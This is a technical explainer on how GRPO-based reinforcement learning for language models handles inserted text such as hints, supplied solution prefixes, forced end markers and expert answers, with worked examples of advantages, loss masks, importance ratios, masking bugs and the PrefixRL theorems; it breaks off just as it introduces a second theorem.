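# Training on edited, forced or hint-guided rollouts in language-model reinforcement learning

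## How a rollout becomes an update, and where text can be inserted

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a question, a checker scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard version, the model writes every word of the answers it learns from. Many newer methods insert text that the model did not choose, such as the first lines of a correct solution, a hint, an expert's entire answer, or a marker that cuts the model's thinking short. They usually do this so that the model sometimes succeeds on problems it would otherwise always fail. But the model then trains on an edited record of its own behaviour, and it may come to expect the edits, rely on them, recognise them or correct for them. Which of these happens plausibly depends on how the update treats the inserted words.

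### From eight answers to one update

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A sampler draws one token using these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In reinforcement learning, a rule like this for choosing the next step is called a policy. A rollout is one complete answer generated during training, including any text the training procedure inserts.

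Most of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the reward a partial answer is likely to earn. GRPO drops that network and compares the rewards of several answers to the same question.

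Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts for the problem "How many positive divisors does 720 have?" The standard method is to factor 720 into 2⁴ × 3² × 5, add one to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. Two rollouts end in 30 and the other six do not. Some of the six get 24 because they use 2³ instead of 2⁴. The checker looks only at the final answer and gives a rollout 1 if it is 30 and 0 otherwise.

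The group average is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A rollout's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which is +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, because the steps are not scored separately. This is crude, because when a rollout factors 720 correctly but makes an error in the last multiplication, the update lowers the probability of the correct factorisation as well as that of the error.

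(Some versions leave out the division. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, does so, and the advantages here would then be +0.75 and −0.25. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, explains the trade-off: dividing gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all answers agree.)

The advantages then enter the objective that training tries to increase:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{L_{i,t}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}}{G\,T_i},\qquad L_{i,t}=\min\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\,\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big)$$

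$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

x is the problem, G is the number of rollouts (eight), T_i is the length of rollout i in tokens, r_i is its score and A_i is its advantage. y_{i,t} is the token at position t of rollout i, and y_{i,<t} is everything before it in that rollout. θ is the model's parameters, π_θ is the policy under training, and π_old is the slightly older version that sampled the rollouts. L_{i,t} is what a single token contributes, and dividing by G and T_i turns the sums into averages over rollouts and over the tokens in each. KL is a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference copy of the model, and β sets its strength. Many reasoning setups omit this penalty.

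The importance ratio ρ is a token's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under whatever produced it. For example, the old policy might give the exponent 4 in one of the correct rollouts a probability of 0.30. At the first gradient step the two policies are identical, so the ratio is 1. If further steps on the same batch raise the probability to 0.33, the ratio is 1.1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the objective becomes flat once the ratio passes 1.2, here at a probability of 0.36, and the token stops contributing to the gradient. In a failed rollout, where training lowers the token's probability, this happens once the ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping only blocks further movement in the intended direction past these limits. If other updates have lowered the probability of a token in a correct rollout, the algorithm can still raise it.

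The limit's effect depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. The RLHF Book gives one to four as common practice. With a single step, the ratio stays at 1, so the limit has no effect. With several steps, the limit restricts rare tokens most, because it is relative to the starting probability. A token that starts at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before the batch stops increasing its probability.

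Data is on-policy if the policy being trained produced it and off-policy if something else did. The behaviour policy is the distribution that produced a given token. Even ordinary training is a little off-policy, because large systems generate rollouts on some processors while others update the model, so the rollouts come from an outdated version. The RLHF Book also notes that the generating and training software can give slightly different probabilities for identical parameters. Importance ratios are meant to correct differences of roughly this size. A sentence inserted from someone else's solution creates a much larger difference if it contains tokens to which the policy gives almost no probability.

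A loss mask excludes chosen tokens from the loss. It is a list of zeros and ones, one per token, and the code multiplies each token's loss term by the matching number. Masks were in common use before anyone thought of using them to handle hints. In *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine, the mask removes the retrieved passages, so gradient flows only through the reasoning, queries and answers that the policy generated. Models have therefore long trained on transcripts containing words they did not choose, though in search the format usually marks those words as coming from outside. Masking can also change the weight of the remaining tokens. The RLHF Book's sample code divides each rollout's total by the number of unmasked tokens, so masking half of a rollout doubles the weight of each token in the other half.

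### Why eight failures change nothing

If all eight rollouts fail, every score is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. (The code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Each token's term in the objective is then a ratio multiplied by zero, so the scores produce no update, even if some answers were nearly right. The drift penalty, if it is on, may still change the model, but it carries no information about which answers are right. Such a group is called a zero-advantage group.

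If one rollout in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, whereas all eight get zero if none succeeds. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) calls this abrupt change a "learning cliff".

Eight successes cancel out in the same way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a short proof covering both cases, but treats total failure as the central one, and reasonably so: a model that always succeeds has little left to learn from the problem. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. For groups of eight this gives:

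| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance that all eight fail | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99.2% |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses the 83.2% figure to define success rates between 20% and 80% as the range where GRPO reliably gets a signal. Below that range, extra sampling helps slowly. At a success rate of 0.1%, all 64 rollouts in a group still fail 94% of the time. Some problems are much harder. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a problem "hard" only if the starting model has practically no chance of a single success in 512 attempts.

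In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how common the stall is by counting the training problems for which plain GRPO never sampled a correct rollout in an entire run. These made up 40.2% of the problems for Llama-3.2-3B, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B. All three models trained on the same problems, so the differences reflect how strong each model already was. Even on Qwen3-4B, where the stall was rare, supplying hints after failed groups beat plain GRPO by 1.3 points while making only 0.3% more of the problems usable, which suggests that hints also help in some other way.

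*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of all-failed problems and a model's relative performance across checkpoints. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse checkpoint fails on more problems regardless of how the training algorithm handles them.

One response is to discard zero-advantage groups and sample other problems. This saves computation, but it cannot produce a success on problems where the model has none, and Liao and colleagues point out that it shifts training towards easier problems. The alternative is to help the model solve the hard problems, which is the purpose of most inserted text. On hard problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0.091 without help and 0.790 when the model received a full solution prefix.

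### Where the text goes, who writes it and when

Help can be placed in the prompt, before the rollout. For the divisor problem, it could be the sentence "Factor 720 into primes first." The policy still writes the whole answer, but every token now depends on a sentence that will be absent when people use the model. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a second model to write such hints from the problem, one failed rollout and a reference solution. The policy then tries the problem again with the hint attached. They distinguish a nudge such as "try factoring the left-hand side" from a hint that states the factorisation outright. In Liao and colleagues' method, the policy writes its own hint by condensing the reference solution into a short plan.

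The training procedure can also supply the start of the answer, say "720 = 2⁴ × 3² × 5. To build a divisor," and leave the model to continue. Beliaev takes the opening of a reference solution, cut at the end of a sentence, and puts it in the assistant's message, which normally holds only the model's own words. The checker scores the opening and the continuation together. Setlur and colleagues take their openings mainly from the starting model. They sample it until an attempt is correct, then keep the opening of that attempt.

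Text can be inserted in the middle of a rollout only after something has read it. In *MInTRL* (2026), a judge model finds the earliest wrong step, and a correction is inserted there. If the rollout begins "720 = 2³ × 3² × 5", the correction might be "that product is only 360, so the power of 2 must be 4". *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, which are models that act through software tools. A corrector rewrites the faulty step with as few changes as it can, in the policy's own style, and a verifier checks that the new version does not leak the reference answer. An insertion that resembles the model's own writing is presumably harder to recognise as an insertion. *InT* (2026) uses corrections only for fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. The model finds its own error and proposes a correction, and developers fine-tune it on such corrections and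 then train it with ordinary GRPO.

The inserted text can be a single marker that ends the thinking section of a rollout. A rule inserts the marker when the thinking reaches a token limit, perhaps just after "5 × 3", and the model must then answer from what it has. This is one half of a technique called budget forcing.

Finally, the inserted text can be a whole answer. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, build each group of eight from seven of the model's own rollouts and one complete solution by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They too omit the division by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's attempts fail, the expert solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If five of the seven succeed, the expert solution gets only +0.25, the same as each of the model's own successes.

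These methods also differ in who writes the text and in what sets the insertion off.

| Place | Method | Author of the text | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Xia and colleagues | A second model that sees the reference solution | A group in which every rollout fails |
| Prompt | Liao and colleagues | The model itself, from the reference solution | A group in which every rollout fails |
| Start | Beliaev | An expert | Always on hard problems, fading to nothing late in training |
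| Start | Setlur and colleagues | Mainly an older version of the model | Always, on prefixed copies of the problems |
| Middle | *MInTRL* | A judge and corrector | A wrong step, in the early phase of training only |
| Middle | *Rollout-Time Intervention* | A corrector that sees the reference answer | A faulty step |
| End | Forced end marker | A fixed rule | A token limit |
| Whole answer | Yan and colleagues | An expert | Always, one per group |

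The source of the inserted text matters for the importance ratio, which depends on how probable that source made each token. Developers can rerun an older copy of the model to get these probabilities, but they may not be able to get them from a corrector they reach only through an outside service. *MInTRL* has to work around this problem. The trigger for an edit affects whether a model could learn to expect it. A model could in principle predict a cut at a fixed limit from length alone, but it could predict a correction that follows errors only from what it has just written. In the second case, training could reward the model for writing whatever triggers the correction.

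Each token in an edited rollout can be described by what chose it, what text that choice was conditioned on, and whether the token receives gradient. In plain GRPO, a very recent version of the policy chooses every token, conditioned on the problem and its own earlier words, and every token receives gradient. Inserting text can change one of these properties without changing the others. In Beliaev's method, the prefix tokens come from an expert and receive no gradient. The policy writes the tokens after the prefix, and these do receive gradient, but they are conditioned on a prefix the policy didn't write. Agrawal and colleagues stress that a mask decides which tokens receive gradient and doesn't change what the remaining tokens are conditioned on. In the method of Yan and colleagues, by contrast, the expert writes the whole solution, only the original problem precedes it, and all of its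 tokens receive gradient.

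## Masks, importance ratios and imitation losses on inserted tokens

An inserted token can make a model more or less likely to write that token itself, or have no direct effect, depending on how developers treat it in the loss. They can mask it, score it as if the model had sampled it, weight it using the probability with which the training procedure actually produced it, or train the model to imitate it.

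### One token, four weights

Leave clipping aside at first. A token y then contributes Aρ to the GRPO objective, the rollout's advantage times the token's importance ratio. The denominator of the ratio, μ, is the behaviour policy's probability for y. Since μ is a fixed number, differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,(A\,\rho)=A\,\rho\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid\text{context}),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid\text{context})}{\mu(y\mid\text{context})}$$

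The vector ∇log π points in the direction that raises the probability of y. The number in front of it is the gradient weight. Its sign decides whether the update raises or lowers the probability, and its size decides how strongly. All four treatments keep the direction and change only the weight. (GRPO also divides by the number of rollouts and the number of tokens, which the weights below leave out.)

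Suppose a rule inserts the word "Wait" into a solution of the divisor problem, at a point where the policy gives it a probability of 0.02. The finished rollout has an advantage of +1 or −1.

A mask multiplies the token's term by zero, so the weight is 0 in both cases.

Scoring the inserted "Wait" as the model's own token puts the old policy's probability, 0.02, in the denominator of the importance ratio. At the first update the ratio is 0.02/0.02 = 1, so the weight equals the advantage, +1 or −1. A success then makes the model more likely to write "Wait" and a failure makes it less likely, although the model did not choose the word in either case. This is false self-attribution.

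The true behaviour probability of a forced token is 1, because the rule would have inserted it whatever the policy preferred. If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.02, the importance ratio is 0.02/1 = 0.02. With a positive advantage the weight is +0.02, fifty times smaller than if the token were wrongly treated as the policy's own sample. That is reasonable, since the policy would have chosen this token only one time in fifty. The correction is still incomplete, because the forced token provides no data on what would have followed the tokens the policy would have chosen the other 98% of the time.

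With a negative advantage, clipping changes the result:

$$L=\min\big(-1\times0.02,\ -1\times\mathrm{clip}(0.02,\,0.8,\,1.2)\big)=\min(-0.02,\,-0.8)=-0.8$$

The result is a constant, so its gradient is zero. Clipping is meant to stop an update once training has lowered a token's probability by a fifth. Here the ratio is below 0.8 before training has changed the token's probability, so clipping blocks the update from the start. The gradient would become nonzero only if the policy's probability for "Wait" rose above 0.8.

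Imitation adds log π(y) to the objective, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This term has a weight of 1 regardless of the score, though developers usually multiply it by a small coefficient.

| Treatment of the forced token | Weight if the advantage is +1 | Weight if the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 |
| False self-attribution | +1 | −1 |
| True ratio, with clipping | +0.02 | 0 |
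| Imitation | +1 | +1 |

Clipping the true ratio therefore biases the update. Suppose half the rollouts succeed and half fail, for reasons unrelated to "Wait". Without clipping, the weights of +0.02 and −0.02 cancel. Clipping removes the negative weight, so the average is +0.01 and the model slowly becomes more likely to write the word. The upper limit of 1.2 never stops this drift, because the ratio here is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

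False self-attribution can do less damage than its large weights suggest. If all eight rollouts in a group contain the same inserted opening, each rollout pushes the probability of the opening's tokens up or down in proportion to its advantage, and the advantages in a group sum to zero. Two successes at +1.73 and six failures at −0.58 therefore cancel at the first update if the rollouts are equally long. But GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length. If the successes take 100 tokens and the failures 200, the upward push is twice the downward one, and the model learns to write the opening because the successes were shorter. If only some of the rollouts contain the insertion, the pushes may not cancel even at equal lengths, and the model learns to write the inserted text when those rollouts score higher on average than the rest.

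### Long insertions and unlikely prefixes

Most insertions are longer than one word. Strict importance sampling multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in a rollout and weights the whole rollout by the product. If the training procedure forces 100 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the product of their ratios is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. This factor scales down the update for every token, including those the model wrote itself, so the model learns almost nothing from the rollout. Even at 0.9 per token, the product is only about 1 in 38,000. The product is the probability that the policy would have written the passage unaided, and developers insert text where that probability is tiny. Taking the hundredth root of the product in the first example gives 0.5, but this is a per-token average and no longer measures how unlikely the passage was.

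GRPO gives each token only its own ratio, which avoids the vanishing product but ignores how likely the policy was to reach that point at all. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, call the missing factor the prefix occupancy ratio:

$$R_{t-1}=\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}\rho_j=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{<t}\mid x)}{\mu(y_{<t}\mid x)}$$

They illustrate it with a two-token answer. To put numbers on their example, suppose the behaviour policy starts with token c half the time, and the current policy does so only five times in a million. After c, both policies always write h. The ratio is 0.00001 for c and exactly 1 for h. The ratio for h makes it look like ordinary on-policy data, even though the current policy almost never writes the c that leads to it.

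Their theorem generalises this. It compares two distributions over token positions: how often each token occurs in the training data, and how often it would occur if the current policy had written everything before it. Take a set of later tokens that makes up a share m of the data and at most rm after this reweighting. The Pearson chi-square divergence between the two distributions is then at least

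$$\frac{m\,(1-r)^2}{r}$$

In the example, counting both positions equally, m is 0.25 and r is 0.00001, so the divergence is at least about 25,000. The divergence grows without limit as r shrinks, while the ratio for h stays at 1, so even a strict limit on per-token ratios cannot detect this kind of mismatch. The theorem does not prove that training will fail. It also holds in only one direction, because unlikely prefixes contribute very little to the divergence when the two distributions are swapped.

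The evidence of actual harm comes from experiments by Tian and colleagues, who reused each batch of rollouts for 1,024 updates, where about four is standard, and widened the ratio limits to between 0 and 5. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose early and then collapsed. In below-average rollouts, they looked for tokens whose ratio had fallen below 0.0001. Masking the tokens that came later in the same rollouts prevented the collapse, even with the low-ratio tokens left in, whereas masking only the low-ratio tokens did not. Their final method drops any below-average rollout that contains such a token. It averaged 48.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 41.8% for ordinary GRPO with the same heavy reuse and 47.3% for GRPO with standard reuse. On Qwen3-Base-8B, however, it scored 48.2%, below standard GRPO's 50.3%.

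Training made these prefixes unlikely by suppressing them, whereas an inserted prefix may be unlikely from the start. Masking an inserted prefix and training on the continuation resembles the version that collapsed, since both remove the improbable tokens and keep what follows them. The resemblance is limited because most prefix methods sample new continuations from a recent policy and use them for a few updates, while the collapse came after many updates on the same failed answers. The ratios on the newly sampled tokens therefore start near 1, and normal clipping applies.

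Omitting the factor R is an error only under the unguided objective, which is the expected score without help. Under that objective, the continuation should carry R, which is close to zero. The guided objective is the expected score when the prefix is present. It treats the prefix as part of the question, so the policy need not have been likely to write it. Per-token ratios with a masked prefix omit R, so they optimise the guided objective, as PrefixRL (Setlur et al.) does.

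*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a compromise between per-token ratios and their full product. Its algorithm adds up how far the current policy has diverged over the preceding tokens. Once the total uses up a budget, the algorithm masks updates that would increase the divergence but still allows those that reduce it.

### Masking a replayed prefix

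*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a masked prefix to bring each group's success rate close to 50%, where successes and failures provide the most contrast. The policy first makes eight attempts at a task. If one or two succeed, the policy then continues from the opening of a successful attempt. If six or seven succeed, it continues from the opening of a failed attempt, which makes the task harder. In the divisor problem, the model might have to continue from the incorrect factorization "720 = 2³ × 3² × 5" and still reach 30. The method adds no prefix for groups with three to five successes and discards groups with none or eight.

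A controller adjusts the prefix length separately for groups with one, two, six and seven successes. It keeps a moving average of the success rate after replay. When that average is more than three percentage points from 50%, the controller lengthens or shortens the prefix by 5% of the original attempt. For coding agents, the procedure also reruns the saved commands so the files and the conversation match the point from which the model continues.

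The mask sets the loss to zero on everything the assistant wrote before the new continuation. Zhu and colleagues explain that without the mask, the old tokens would receive the advantage of a rollout they did not come from. They trained two models on software tasks and two on mathematics, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified (real programming issues) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition).

| Model and test | Score without replay | Score with replay | Hours to reach the baseline's best level, without and with replay |
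|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 36.8% | 42.2% | 268.0 and 172.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, SWE-bench Verified | 24.7% | 29.5% | 133.1 and 66.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 57.1% | 67.9% | 45.4 and 36.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 59.0% | 66.2% | 49.5 and 29.5 |

The scores favor the method because they come from the step where the replay run peaked. On Qwen3-14B, the baseline later reached 27.4%, which cuts the gap from almost five points to about two. Each score averages eight evaluations of one checkpoint, so it does not capture variation between training runs. The time savings are better supported because they are large and appear on all four models.

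In ablations on the 4B model, the baseline reached its best training score after 211 steps, replay with a fixed half-length prefix after 131, and the full method after 110. Adaptive replay on the hard groups alone took 186 steps, so replaying failed openings on the easy groups contributed much of the gain. These ablations isolate the effects of replay, adaptation and the choice of groups, but not of the mask. The results therefore show that training on continuations of masked prefixes can work well, without showing how much the mask helped. Some of the unwanted gradient would have cancelled even without the mask, because eight continuations shared each prefix.

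According to Zhu and colleagues, masking is common but not universal in related methods. PrefixRL and the self-hinting method of Liao and colleagues exclude supplied text from the loss, four other hint methods do so partly, and UFT, which combines supervised and reinforcement training, does not. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies masking to agents that can return to an earlier state. After a return, the retained history serves as context, and the loss for that continuation includes only the new attempt.

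### What a mask leaves in place

Masking saves only part of the computation. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) masks tokens at random to save computation. This reduces work in the backward pass, but the model must still process the masked tokens to compute the probabilities of later ones.

Gradients also flow through the inserted text, even when its tokens are masked from the loss. The loss on a later token depends on the model's internal representations of earlier tokens, so training adjusts the parameters that produce and use those representations. Masking the inserted sentence "Factor 720 into primes first" removes the direct pressure on the model to write it, but the model can still get better at following it and come to rely on it.

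The length of masked text can also affect the update. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to use a search engine, divides each rollout's total loss by the number of unmasked tokens, as does the sample code in the RLHF Book. If the code divides by the number of all tokens instead, an edit rule that inserts longer text on harder problems reduces the weight of the model's own tokens on those problems.

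The KL penalty needs its own mask, because a token masked only in the reward term can still receive gradient from the penalty. Jin and colleagues mask both terms, as does *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which masks the final answer that the model itself wrote. One common form of the penalty, which *Don't Peek at the Answer* uses, is r − log r − 1, where r is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Suppose the reference model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.02. If the policy's probability has risen to 0.04, the penalty pushes it down with weight 0.5β. If it has fallen to 0.01, the penalty pushes it up with weight β. An unmasked penalty thus keeps the probability of inserted text near its starting value. This may help stop the model from learning to write the insertions itself, but the penalty on these tokens no longer estimates the KL divergence, because the policy did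 not sample them.

*MRC-MMAgent* (2026), which trains several cooperating roles, objects to masking on principle because it changes the training target. The paper derives the difference between the masked and full gradients, including the change in length normalisation. The derivation is sound, but the objection applies only where the full gradient was the right target. The derivation treats the removed tokens as the policy's own choices. The policy did not choose the tokens in a hint or a search result, and masking is used there precisely to remove their contribution to the full gradient.

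### Training with and without the mask

In March 2025, Jin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of masked and unmasked external text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO to answer questions using retrieved passages, once with the passages masked from the loss and once without the mask. Across seven datasets, an average of 43.1% of answers were exactly correct with the mask and 34.3% without it. Without the mask, a failed rollout lowers the probability of every word in the retrieved passages, which can be long, even if the passages were accurate and the mistake came later.

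If the model neither searches nor answers in the required format, the system appends the first-person text "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the rollout. The paper's formula defines the mask only for tokens that the model generated or the system retrieved. The appended text is neither, so the formula doesn't specify whether to mask it.

Short insertions that resemble the model's own writing may not need a mask. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small controller that encourages words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "However" at the start of a sentence when the model is uncertain how to continue. The controller raises the chosen word's probability to 0.5, and the model samples from the altered distribution. By design, the update treats the word as if the model had sampled it without guidance. It computes both the numerator and the denominator of the importance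 ratio from the unaltered probabilities, and the paper states that this does not correct for the guidance. If the policy originally gave the word a probability of 0.02, the true ratio is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, but the computed ratio starts at 1.

Leaving the encouraged words unmasked did no visible harm. The guided version had the highest average score in all four combinations of two models and two training algorithms, 1.1 to 2.8 points above the strongest baseline. The baselines trained without the controller, so the comparison does not show whether masking the encouraged words would have worked better. There are still reasons to expect little harm. The encouraged words are single words that the policy might well have chosen, and two of the ten rollouts in each group receive no guidance, so the update can compare answers with and without these words. Much of the method's purpose is also to teach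 the policy to write them.

Imitation on tool output can also help, which at first seems to contradict Jin and colleagues. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that work through a computer terminal. It keeps GRPO on the agent's commands and adds an imitation loss, with a coefficient of 0.05, on the terminal's output. The baseline uses the same GRPO recipe but masks that output. On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 tasks with five attempts each, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 2.70% of attempts with GRPO alone and 5.17% with the added loss. For Qwen3-14B, the rates were 5.17% and 10.79%. The counts are small, rising from 12 to 23 successes out of 445 attempts for the 8B model and from 23 to 48 for the 14B model, but gains on three other test sets support the result. A model that had already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations gained almost nothing on TerminalBench-2.0,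 going from 7.64% to 7.87%.

The two findings are compatible because the gradient weights differ. Without a mask, a policy-gradient loss lowers the probability of accurate tool output whenever the rollout scores below average. An imitation loss always raises that probability, and its small coefficient keeps it from overwhelming the rest of the training. Shrivastava and colleagues found coefficients of 0.01 to 0.05 productive. At 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into useless commands whose output was easy to predict. The imitation loss does not directly reward choosing such commands, so the collapse presumably happens because the same parameters predict the output and choose the commands.

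Their measurements also bear on whether models learn to expect inserted text. On trajectories from another model, GRPO with masked output barely changed how well the agent predicted the terminal's replies. Imitation cut the average prediction error (cross-entropy) for Qwen3-14B from 0.24 to 0.07 on held-out tasks similar to the training tasks. Models learned fixed text even more easily. The system adds a standard warning when a command has the wrong format, and models trained to imitate these warnings memorised them within about 60 steps. The imitation loss therefore excluded them.

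However, masking tokens out of the loss can still change how well a model predicts them. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) studies the supervised fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning. On 300 held-out trajectories, a model trained only on the agent's actions predicted terminal output worse than the original model did. Training on both actions and output preserved this ability, including on text beyond the fixed header that begins each reply, and led to better results in the reinforcement learning that followed. Action-only training worsens prediction because it changes parameters that the model also uses to predict output, and masking the output cannot prevent this.

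These results do not transfer directly to hints and forced markers. Terminal output follows from the agent's command and appears in a separate part of the transcript. A model that learns to predict it learns what commands do, and the terminal still supplies the real output. Hints and forced markers are instead inserted into the model's own answer, with no such separation, so training that raises the probability of "Wait" or of a marker that ends the thinking also makes the model more likely to write it unprompted.

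### Faults that put gradient on the wrong tokens

A bug can make the training code apply a different treatment from the one the developer chose. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (29 May 2026) describes a common cause. The code turns the model's tokens into text, perhaps to look for a tool call, and later turns the text back into tokens, which may differ from the originals. For example, the model may sample "he" and then "llo", but the tokeniser may encode the same text as the single token "hello". The update then trains on a token the model never sampled, and all later tokens shift one position earlier.

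Re-encoding sampled text can cause occasional unexplained spikes in the loss and, eventually, an error about mismatched array shapes, though often nothing crashes. Methods that insert text are particularly at risk because they cut solutions at sentence boundaries and join them to sampled text. If the code joins them as text rather than as tokens, the last sampled token and the first inserted one can merge. Hugging Face recommends keeping the sampled tokens in one continuous list, appending new tokens to it, and never re-encoding text that came from the model.

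This works only if the template that formats the conversation leaves earlier tokens unchanged when a tool result arrives. Of the 19 model families in the article, all but Qwen3 met this condition. Qwen3's template removes an empty thinking block when a tool result follows, which a one-line change fixes. Agents that summarise or delete parts of their own history cause a deeper problem, because the model never sampled the rewritten history. The article's solution is to treat everything up to the last rewrite as part of the prompt and mask it. In a long task, this may leave only the last few hundred tokens to train on.

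*What Broke & Why* (2026) advises building the mask piece by piece as the rollout grows, and suggests three automatic checks: that the mask is as long as the token list, that it contains only zeros and ones, and that at least one token remains unmasked. These checks catch gross errors, but a mask that is shifted by one token can pass all three.

Such a slip is easy to make, because a language model's output at one position gives the probabilities for the token at the next. The code has to shift the tokens by one place to line them up with their probabilities, and must shift the mask in the same way. If the mask isn't shifted, each token takes the mask value of the token before it. For a long inserted prefix, the damage is slight, because only the first sampled token after the prefix drops out of the loss. But if a rule forces a single "Wait" between sampled tokens, the mask's zero falls on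 the token after it, and "Wait", which the mask was meant to exclude, receives full gradient. If the mask slips the other way, the zero falls on the token before "Wait", which again stays in the loss. The loss curve may look normal, but printing and reading the unmasked tokens reveals the error.

A forced token can also be recorded with the wrong probability. Generation software commonly stores the policy's probability for each token alongside the text. For a forced "Wait", it might store 0.02 when the true behaviour probability is 1. The ratio then starts at 1, and a developer who intended to use the true ratio gets false self-attribution. This error is hard to spot in the logs because healthy on-policy data also has ratios of 1. Correct records look more suspicious, since the forced token starts with a ratio of 0.02 and, in failed rollouts, counts as clipped before training has changed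 anything. Developers can test for the error by computing the ratios before the first gradient step. Sampled tokens should have ratios close to 1, and an unlikely forced token should have a ratio far below 1.

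## Training the model to finish a supplied partial solution

When the supplied opening is masked, the model practises finishing solutions but gets no direct practice at starting them. In use it has to start them itself, so this training is worth doing only if practice at finishing also makes the model better at starting. In several experiments it does, though researchers disagree about why.

### PrefixRL step by step

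PrefixRL begins with one correct solution to each training problem. Setlur and colleagues usually sample these solutions from the starting model. If one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, finding a correct solution takes about 2,000 attempts on average. Developers need to do this sampling only once, and they can also reuse correct attempts from earlier training runs.

The procedure then cuts each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and appends the text before each cut, the opening, to the problem. A set of 1,000 problems gives 3,000 prefixed problems in addition to the 1,000 plain ones. The current model writes a group of completions for each prefixed problem and a group of full answers for each plain one. The procedure scores responses within each group as usual and excludes the opening from the loss. Prefixed and plain problems go into the same training run, and the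 openings stay fixed as the model trains.

The length of the opening matters because a longer opening does not make a problem steadily easier. Setlur and colleagues measured the starting model's success rate on five hard problems, using openings of different lengths. The rate stayed near zero until the opening included the step that reveals the strategy (in one case a lemma of Erdős), then jumped. In the divisor problem, that step would be the factorisation of 720. Openings that include such a step therefore produce far fewer zero-advantage groups.

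### What the theorems guarantee

PrefixRL maximises the sum of the success rates on plain and prefixed problems:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{x}\Big(J_x(\pi)+\sum_{h}J_{x,h}(\pi)\Big)$$

J_x(π) is the policy's success rate on problem x without help, and J_{x,h}(π) is its success rate when starting from the first h tokens of the stored solution. Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the whole sum also maximises the unaided part. They assume that every stored solution is correct and that some policy in the model class (some setting of the model's parameters) writes exactly those solutions with probability 1.

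The proof uses the assumed policy, which solves every plain problem. This policy also solves every prefixed problem, because it continues each opening just as the stored solution does. Its success rates are therefore all 1, which gives the largest possible sum. Any other policy that reaches this sum must also have every rate at 1, so it solves every plain problem too.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that some available policy can solve every problem. Without it, improving on prefixed problems can conflict with improving on plain ones. Suppose each problem has one prefixed copy and training can reach only two policies. One succeeds on 50% of the plain problems and 55% of the prefixed ones, for a total of 1.05. The other succeeds on 20% and 90%, for 1.10. The second policy scores higher on the objective, though it is much worse without help. The theorem also describes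 only the optimum, which real training does not reach. Agrawal and colleagues make the related objection that training with help present optimises the wrong objective.

A second theorem bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one after T updates with N completions each:

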